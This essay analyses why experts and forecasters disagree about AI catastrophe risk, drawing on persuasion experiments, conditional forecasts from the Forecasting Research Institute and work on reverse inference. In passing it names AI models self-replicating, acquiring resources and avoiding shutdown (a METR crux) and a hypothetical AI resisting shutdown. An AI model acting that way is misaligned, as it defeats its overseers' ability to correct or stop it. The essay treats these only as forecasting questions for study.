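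The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the direct effect, so a message twice as persuasive needs a quarter as many people. Conversations with a chatbot can be more persuasive than reading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two OpenAI models changed British adults' political opinions 41% and 52% more than static messages from the same models did.

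The conversation has to be open about its subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because the subject never came up for 40% of that group. Others had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

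Dialogues with an AI model about conspiracy theories have larger effects. To find out why these dialogues work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, the model reduced belief by 10.9 points out of 100 with its usual approach, but by only 3.8 points when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Neither telling the model to inform rather than persuade nor telling participants in advance that it would try to change their minds made a detectable difference, though the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the dialogue's effect.

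The table shows how many people a study of each of these treatments would need if 20% of the treatment's effect spread to a related belief and researchers used only the later answers.

| Treatment | Direct effect (standard deviations) | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 340,000 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 3,030 |
| One tailored message about a conspiracy theory | 0.69 | 820 |
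| A dialogue about a conspiracy theory | 0.88 | 510 |

The last two rows are too optimistic for beliefs about AI. The participants in those rows all started in the upper half of the belief scale, which makes the standard deviation small and the standardized effect look large. If the standard deviation were 25 points, as it might be in a more varied sample, the dialogue's effect would be about 0.52 standard deviations and the experiment would need about 1,400 people per arm.

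The evidence on AI timelines is also much less one-sided than the evidence on most conspiracy theories, so a model that sticks to the facts has less evidence to persuade people with. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points, but reduced other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, by only 5.

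A live dialogue is also harder to keep to one premise. Someone discussing timelines with a chatbot may well ask whether AGI would be dangerous, and the answer could change A and C directly. A single tailored message is somewhat less persuasive, but researchers can screen it beforehand and remove anything about control or catastrophe.

When the dialogue is about AI, the chatbot's own ability can also affect what participants believe. If it argues very well that AGI is decades away, its skill is some evidence against that claim. Control participants should therefore talk to the same chatbot about something else, so that everyone sees how capable it is. Researchers could also present the chatbot as a human expert. Boissin and colleagues found that doing so did not weaken the chatbot's effect, but this approach would mean misleading participants.

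In the 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, discussing one conspiracy theory with an AI also reduced belief in theories that were not discussed, probably by more than the 18% given earlier. That figure counts only the fall in the treatment group. Average belief in the 15 widespread theories rose by 1.64 points in the control group, so the difference between the groups was 4.7 points, or 28% of the effect on the discussed theory. These figures may change slightly because a September 2026 correction, which accompanies Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The conclusion about unrelated theories still stands.

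Those dialogues probably made people warier of conspiracy theories in general. Similarly, a dialogue that debunks one AI forecast might make people more sceptical of all AI forecasts, and C would then fall without anyone inferring it from T. Comparing a dialogue based on facts with one that avoids them could help to detect this. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model used many more stories and metaphors when it could not use evidence. If the change in C were the same proportion of the change in T for both kinds of dialogue, it would be more plausible that they changed C by changing beliefs about timelines.

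It is unclear how long the effects would last. In the 2024 experiment, belief in the theory discussed had not significantly recovered after two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only 36% to 42% of the effect on political opinions remained after one month. If 40% of an effect of 0.36 remained, a 20% spillover would be about 0.03, and detecting it would take roughly 19,000 people per arm. Persuading two arms in opposite directions and adjusting for participants' earlier answers would reduce this to about 1,700. Measuring beliefs again after a month is still worthwhile, because people may need time to work out what a new belief implies, and they have less reason to please the researcher by then.

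No experiment on AI experts could be that large. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has 339 of them, enough for two groups of about 170. One group could receive arguments for shorter timelines and the other for longer ones. If earlier answers correlated with later ones at 0.8, the arguments would have to move T by about 0.46 standard deviations in each direction for the experiment to detect a 20% spillover on C. At the Harvard event, the people who knew the subject best changed their estimates least. But conspiracy believers who had already heard many counterarguments responded to the dialogues about as much as those who had not, so experts may be easier to persuade than the Harvard results suggest.

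## Do people's own conditional forecasts explain their disagreement?

Conditional forecasts need far fewer participants than persuasion experiments, so researchers can use them to study AI experts. A researcher asks people how likely a catastrophe would be if something else happened, such as rapid AI progress. The answers show how much a person's overall estimate depends on that premise, at least by that person's own account.

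### Splitting a disagreement in two

The method needs three numbers from each person: the probability that the premise is true, the probability of catastrophe if it is true, and the probability of catastrophe if it is false. Together they imply an overall estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(premise true) × P(catastrophe if true) + P(premise false) × P(catastrophe if false)

The researcher also asks for the overall estimate directly and compares it with the one implied by the other answers. Someone who gives a condition a 30% chance, and the outcome a 10% chance if the condition holds and 2% if it doesn't, should have an overall estimate of 4.4%. If they say 20%, they did not derive it from these three numbers. A match is weaker evidence that they did, because someone who starts from 4.4% can choose the other answers to fit.

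The Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts in Wave 9 of its expert panel, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

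| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept the figures for 2100 and treat slow progress as the only alternative to rapid progress. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. Their overall estimates are then 2.8% and 9.2%. The 6.4-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is, so they will agree once they learn how fast AI is progressing.

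People can also differ in their conditionals. Call the probability of catastrophe if the premise is true, minus the probability if it is false, the premise's *effect* for that person. The gap between two people is then the sum of three parts:

- the difference in P(premise true) × the average effect
- the difference in P(catastrophe if true) × the average P(premise true)
- the difference in P(catastrophe if false) × the average P(premise false)

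If the second person's conditionals are 30% and 6% instead of 10% and 2%, their overall estimate is 27.6% and the gap is 24.8 points. The two people's disagreement about the premise accounts for 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 points of that gap, and their different conditionals account for the other 12.

If two people both held the median expert's conditional forecasts, disagreement about the speed of progress could make their risk estimates differ by at most 8 percentage points. Two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 25% must therefore disagree about what a given speed of progress would lead to. The panel's written reasons include such a disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

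The published medians allow a rough consistency check. When given no scenario, the experts had a median forecast of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, these figures would imply a 24% and a 25% chance of rapid progress. The two results agree well and are close to the 23% of votes the panel had expected the rapid scenario to receive. Some of this agreement is luck, since the panel's earlier question also had a moderate scenario and each median can come from a different person. The institute could use individual answers to run the same check and split the gaps.

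Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median forecast was a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI, and the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, that share was about 30%. The implied risk from other causes is roughly 5% in both scenarios. So imagining rapid progress seems to have made the experts more worried about AI in particular, which looks more like inference than a general change of mood.

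### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute had already used conditional forecasts to study a much larger disagreement. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in its 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the institute therefore ran the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results.

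The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%, and found many of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

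Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They and the organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. Everyone then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 candidates and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

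The medians moved only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12% for the sceptics and from 25% to 20% for the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups changed their views so little. In a survey at the end, each side summarised most of the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the summary that Rosenberg and colleagues posted online noticed that when the sceptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out its first one, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

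For each crux, participants gave their overall probability of catastrophe, the probability of the crux, and the probability of catastrophe if the crux happened. The organisers used these to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the crux did *not* happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the data, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve (all names are aliases). She put catastrophe at 3% and gave a certain kind of AI-assisted cyberattack a 15% chance, but her estimate of catastrophe stayed at 3% if the attacks happened, so the question was not a crux for her.

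Calculating the fourth number, the probability of catastrophe if the crux does not happen, saves time but weakens the check for consistency, which can then detect only impossible answers. Six of the 647 sets of answers were impossible even after the organisers had asked for revisions. The calculated number can also be sensitive to the other estimates when they are small. If a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and that of a crux at 5%, raising their estimate of catastrophe given the crux from 1% to 1.9% cuts the calculated number from about 0.05% to 0.005%.

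### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by two measures. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux,

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability, a, is from an old one, b:

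KL[a, b] = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The logarithms are to base 10. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance, and would change their catastrophe estimate to 28% if the crux happened and 15.7% if it didn't. The crux then has a VOI of 0.0045. That is about 2% of the maximum possible VOI, 0.217, which a question would have if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

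The percentage is more useful than the raw score for comparing the two camps. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, but the second change's raw score is still about nine times as high. As a percentage of the maximum score possible from each starting point, the first change scores 4.9% and the second 0.8%.

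*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement, D, is the divergence counted in both directions, KL[a, b] + KL[b, a], and

VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C (the geometric mean of their odds). A positive VOD means they should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart.

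The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest such crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking, by share of disagreement removed, gave these forecasts:

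| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds this | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22%, and the VOD is 5.35% of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as closing 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a narrowing of 1.0 point.)

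Splitting the gap as before gives a similar result. Blake and Yael's disagreement about whether METR will find these abilities accounts for 0.9 points, and differences in their conditional forecasts account for the other 21.8. If Blake adopted Yael's probability for the finding and kept his own conditional forecasts, his estimate of catastrophe would stay at 0.20%.

The two results are similar because people whose forecasts are consistent cannot expect their estimates to move in any particular direction, since the possible rises and falls must average out. Yael therefore expects her estimate to stay at 22.9% on average. Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does, so he expects her estimate to fall. If they agreed about the finding's probability, neither calculation would show any expected narrowing of their disagreement. A strong crux therefore requires two people who disagree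 about whether something will happen but roughly agree about what it would mean.

### Each camp has its own cruxes

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the most informative questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| By 2030 | Concerned: probability | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
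|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the abilities described above | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts broadly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
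| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power, which fits their argument that killing everyone is very hard. Both groups gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved, but a solution would remove nearly all of the concerned group's worry and none of the sceptics'. Six questions had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

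Among the questions to be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was the question about alignment researchers' views, which had 2.43% of the maximum value of information for them and 0% for the median sceptic. For the sceptics, it was the question about superforecasters' views, which had 1.15% of the maximum for them and 0.43% for the concerned group.

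This might suggest that people learn their estimates from their group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared. The forecasts can't distinguish these explanations, because a person would follow their peers in either case. One sceptic did plainly defer to others during the project, doubling a forecast because most other people's were higher and citing the wisdom of crowds.

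The answer to the question about alignment researchers would also be expected to increase disagreement between the camps. Riley, who was concerned, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The gap would be expected to grow because both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds.

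### Is a disposition behind the conditionals?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement about 2100 does not come from different expectations about 2030. They suggest that the camps have different worldviews, which affect what people count as good evidence on other subjects as well as AI. A participant called Teshi said the camps start from different defaults, with sceptics asking which events would all have to happen for humanity to die out and concerned participants asking which would all have to happen for it to survive.

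The choice of default can greatly change the estimated risk. If extinction requires four steps and each has a 20% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three steps and each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 27%. Both calculations are reasonable in form, and their results happen to be close to the two camps' medians. Temperament or training could determine which one someone uses, and that choice would then shape their answers to every conditional question.

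Readers of the online summary doubted that this was a general difference in outlook. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought the arguments resulted from the position itself, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Testing the worldview hypothesis would require asking the same people about other subjects.

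Disagreement about conditionals is also weak evidence for a disposition, because a conditional can depend on further premises. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). If an existential catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the final medians imply a risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group once it exists. But the groups also disagreed about how long such an AI would take to outgrow human control, whether it would develop goals that lead to extinction, and how well society would respond, and people can infer their estimates of the conditional risk from these premises.

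Some of these long-run premises differed greatly. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on whether AI would *ever* do severe harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being:

| Severe harm from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
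|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

A belief that the world changes slowly would produce this pattern, whether the belief comes from temperament or from history. General optimism or pessimism would not easily produce it, since an optimist should expect things to go well in later centuries too. But timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The two groups' median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were still 32% and 1%.

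People in the same camp can draw opposite conclusions from the same long-run premise. One of the largest disagreements was over whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, with medians of 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the sceptics. But participants were also split on what such growth would mean. Vincent, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because he thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI had a lot in common. Stella, also concerned, put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. A survey could therefore find no correlation between expected growth and estimates of catastrophe, even if both of them had reasoned carefully from one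 to the other.

A pilot study that METR ran with the institute in 2025 shows more precisely where forecasters disagree. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups then forecast again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. This assumption removed most of the gap, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

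The pilot also asked about extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Asking both groups to suppose that progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close this gap. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from people imagining different events from the same words. The same problem probably affected the 2023 study. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, someone who thinks AI is harmless may picture a trivial case, while someone who is worried may picture a disaster.

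There are other reasons not to conclude from the weak cruxes that a disposition drives the estimates. The organisers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, and many questions could have ranked differently with another 22. Participants considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would have moved them. The 2030 limit also left out the seven decades after it, when most of the events they disagreed about would happen.

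Rosenberg and colleagues add that if people could expect one question to settle a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. This need not be so. In their invented example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't, and finding out who is right would remove about 40% of their disagreement on average. But such a pair would quickly find their crux by talking and could start looking for evidence on it. People who still disagree after years of public debate probably lack an easy crux, whatever produced their beliefs.

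### Do people update as they said they would?

This evidence depends on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Little evidence supports that assumption, and some contradicts it. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates. Their median estimate was 21% whether or not the US government required testing before release, and 20% or 23% depending on whether a set of policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy came into force. Yet when politicians and the public began to take AI risk seriously that spring, one participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason, and two others lowered theirs by 5 and 3 percentage points.

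This isn't a clear contradiction, because none of those policies had come into force, and a change in public attention may be more reassuring than any single law. One question about regulation also had a larger stated effect, with median forecasts of 18% if the regulation passed and 28% if it didn't.

Stated conditional forecasts can also change with a little more thought. In one question, participants had to suppose that AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but fell to 17% in the version that took about an hour, where individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. This reversal suggests that many participants were working out their answers on the spot.

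Comparing their conditional forecasts with their overall estimates led some sceptics to revise the overall estimates. One saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold. Another answered a series of narrower questions about AI risk and got a result about a hundred times lower than their overall estimate of 0.2%. They lowered the estimate only to 0.1%, explaining that they had been "hedging up" because the distant future is so uncertain. Their overall estimate clearly did not come from multiplying the probabilities of the separate premises.

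Small changes in belief like those in the 2023 study also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

A direct test would compare people's conditional forecasts with the estimates they give once the outcomes are known. Most of the 2023 cruxes will be settled by 2030, and the institute could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates. But many events will have happened by then, and the participants gave no forecasts conditional on combinations of them.

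Persuasion experiments offer a quicker test, because each person's conditional forecasts predict how much a change in one belief should shift the other. In the median Wave 9 forecasts, the chance of catastrophe is 8 points higher if progress is rapid. Someone with those forecasts who goes from a 30% to a 50% chance of rapid progress should therefore raise their overall estimate of catastrophe by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. Someone who gives the same estimate for both scenarios should not change it at all. If the first person's estimate rises and the second's doesn't, people reason with their conditionals. If neither changes, people state conditionals when asked but don't use them to revise their beliefs. Researchers should collect the conditionals weeks before the persuasive message, and from only half of the participants, since stating them may make people try to be consistent.

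## Do people work backwards from the probability of catastrophe to the premises?

A person's conditional forecasts show how much they think one belief should affect another, but not which belief they settled on first. Someone may decide that catastrophe is likely (C) and only then conclude that advanced AI is near (T) and that alignment is hard (A), as Heninger suspects many people do.

In the simplest version, a person commits to an estimate, perhaps in public, and then judges arguments by whether they support it. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes something similar in politics. It argues that people often reach a moral view by intuition and then construct factual justifications for it, which like-minded people and media reinforce.

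A person might also answer every question from a general feeling about AI. The feeling would then cause both their estimate of the probability of catastrophe and their answers about the premises, so the causal diagram is a fork, as it is with a shared disposition. But a feeling about AI need not come from a gloomy temperament. Or a person might adopt the estimate of a group they trust and learn the group's reasons later.

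### When working backwards is reasonable

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive soon and a 40% chance that alignment is hard, and treats the two as independent. They also think there is a 60% chance that well-informed people expect a catastrophe if at least one of these is true, and a 10% chance if neither is. They then learn that well-informed people do expect a catastrophe, but not why.

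The chance that at least one premise is true is 70%, so the overall probability of this news was 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

P(A given the news) = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.53

P(T given the news) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.67

Both premises should become more credible, because either would explain why informed people are worried. The increase depends on how strongly the experts' worry supports the premises. If there were a 40% chance that the experts would expect a catastrophe even with both premises false, perhaps because mainly worried people enter the field, the probability of A should rise only to 44%.

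A person's own estimate is usually not evidence of this kind. If they derived it from T and A, using it to raise T and A counts the same evidence twice. If it came from a passing mood, it reveals nothing about alignment. (An experienced researcher's hunch is a harder case, since it may reflect evidence that the researcher can't put into words.)

Sound backward reasoning can also require people to lower their probability for one premise when they become certain of another. Suppose the person in the example now becomes certain that advanced AI is coming soon. Short timelines are enough to explain the experts' worry, so the probability that alignment is hard should fall from 53% back to 40%. Someone answering from a feeling of dread has no reason to lower it after hearing more alarming news.

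### Judging risks and benefits by feeling

The *affect heuristic* is the idea that people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested it on more than 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts said the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low.

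A text about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. The text was meant to give no information about benefits, but it also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. This spillover was 89% as large as the direct effect on the risk rating, whereas Coppock and Green's op-eds produced almost no spillover. Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in ten of twelve cases.

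In individual answers, the texts changed the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text changed the other rating as predicted.

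| Text | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | Rise | −0.14 |

The exception might reflect sensible reasoning, since people seldom tolerate a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The researchers also cite a 2019 study by Raue and colleagues that did not find the usual negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

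A smaller experiment by Finucane and colleagues provides better evidence that feeling plays a role. In it, 54 Australian students rated 23 activities and technologies. Half the students had about five seconds for each rating, which leaves little time for analysis. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit across students was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Researchers could run the same test on T and A. If the two correlate more strongly when people have to answer quickly, a general impression probably explains part of the correlation.

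The affect heuristic predicts that people who dislike AI will expect alignment to be hard, since that would be bad news. Its prediction about timelines is less clear, because someone who dislikes AI might think it is dangerous and coming soon, or might dismiss it as hype. The heuristic also predicts that people who fear AI will expect little benefit from it, so a survey of experts should include questions about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi's public data allow a partial test, because one of their groups read headlines about AI's benefits. If people judge AI by feeling, those headlines should have lowered that group's ratings of AI's risks.

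### How arguments shift towards a verdict

People can also fit premises to a conclusion they have only just reached. In Holyoak and Simon (1999), *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, students judged an invented lawsuit. A software company had collapsed after an investor posted a negative message about it on the internet, and it was now suing him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, what the investor's motive was, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which can be sued for libel) or a telephone system (which can't).

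Before learning about the case, the students rated, on a scale from −5 to +5, similar claims in unrelated settings. After reading the case and giving a verdict, they rated the six points in the case. The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 decided for the company and 22 for the investor.

| | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for the company's position, students who chose the company | 0.37 | 1.42 |
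| Average support for the company's position, students who chose the investor | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Average correlation between the six points | 0.06 | 0.42 |

If the students had reasoned only from the arguments to a verdict, they would have had no reason to make their views of the arguments agree. After the verdict, their views on the six points correlated on average at 0.62 with the verdict and 0.42 with each other. If the verdict were the only thing connecting these views, they would correlate with each other at about 0.39. They were therefore nearly uncorrelated once the verdict was held fixed, as reverse inference predicts.

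Part of the shift may be reasonable, because some of the points are evidence for others. An investor whose message was accurate is more likely to have wanted to warn people. To change just one point, Holyoak and Simon gave 64 other students the same case with different information about the investor's past. Among those who read that he had a history of harming companies, 78% decided for the company, compared with 28% of those who read that he had a history of constructive criticism.

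The investor's past also affected whether students thought that his message was true and that it had caused the collapse. Its effects on their views about whether the internet resembles a newspaper and whether society should regulate online speech were in the expected direction but not significant. Those two questions are the best test of fully irrational spillover, because the investor's character is irrelevant to both, so the evidence for such spillover is weaker than the correlations suggest.

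The process also seems to run in both directions. Some students rated the arguments before giving a final verdict, and most of the shift had already happened by then. However, they had just said which side they leaned towards, so a tentative conclusion may have been enough to cause the shift. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts in another legal case, whether the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to match. These results fit mutual adjustment at least as well as pure reverse inference.

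In a small follow-up, 18 students tried to recall their original ratings a week after the verdict. Those who had decided for the investor remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. The other group remembered theirs accurately. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance, but it is a reason for caution about experts' accounts of how they came to their views on AI.

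### From moral judgements to factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied issues on which people already have strong views. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, they asked 1,567 visitors to a website about capital punishment, forceful interrogation, stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. The more people considered a practice wrong *even if it worked*, the less they believed that it worked. For example, people who objected to condom education on principle tended to think condoms were less effective at preventing pregnancy.

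The survey alone can't show whether moral views shape factual beliefs or the reverse, since people may object to a practice because they think it does harm. Liu and Ditto therefore had people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently right or that it is inherently wrong, without mentioning its good or bad effects. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto report in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that the essays changed factual beliefs as well as moral ones. People who came to see the death penalty as more wrong also came to think that it deterred less crime and killed more innocent people.

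An argument about principle contains no evidence about deterrence, so this result is hard to explain as legitimate updating. But participants may have wanted their second set of answers to look consistent. The result also applies only partly to AI, because a belief about the probability of catastrophe is factual, not moral. The closest parallel would be someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences, and therefore expects the consequences to be bad.

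Expertise may not prevent this. In the survey, moral and factual beliefs were more closely aligned among people who had strong moral convictions and considered themselves well informed. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements but no more accurate.

### Asking for the estimate first or last

The easiest test is to randomise the order of the questions. Half the participants give their probability of catastrophe before answering questions about timelines and alignment, and half afterwards. If people fit their premises to the estimate, their answers about timelines and alignment should correlate more strongly when the estimate comes first. If they reason only from premises to the estimate, the order should not affect that correlation.

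If T and A correlated at 0.40 when the estimate came first and at 0.20 when it came last, a study would need about 325 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the correlations were 0.30 and 0.20, it would need nearly 1,400 per group.

An experiment on political beliefs shows why comparing average answers is not enough. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about six subjects, including migration and animal welfare. One group first said how far they agreed with moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", and then judged how likely it was that factual statements, such as that animals feel less pain than humans, were true. A control group judged the factual statements without seeing the moral ones first.

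The average factual beliefs of the two groups were almost identical. But people on the left and on the right had each moved towards the typical beliefs of their own party, by nearly as much as the gap between the two sides in the control group. A survey on AI could miss a real effect in the same way if worried people raised T and A and unworried people lowered them. Researchers should therefore measure people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe some weeks before the survey, and analyse worried and unworried people separately.

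The main weakness of this test is that people may want to appear consistent. Researchers could reduce this problem by including a premise that can soon be checked, such as how long a coding task AI will be able to complete in a year, and paying participants for accurate forecasts. If estimating the probability of catastrophe first still changed these forecasts, a wish to appear consistent would be a less likely explanation.

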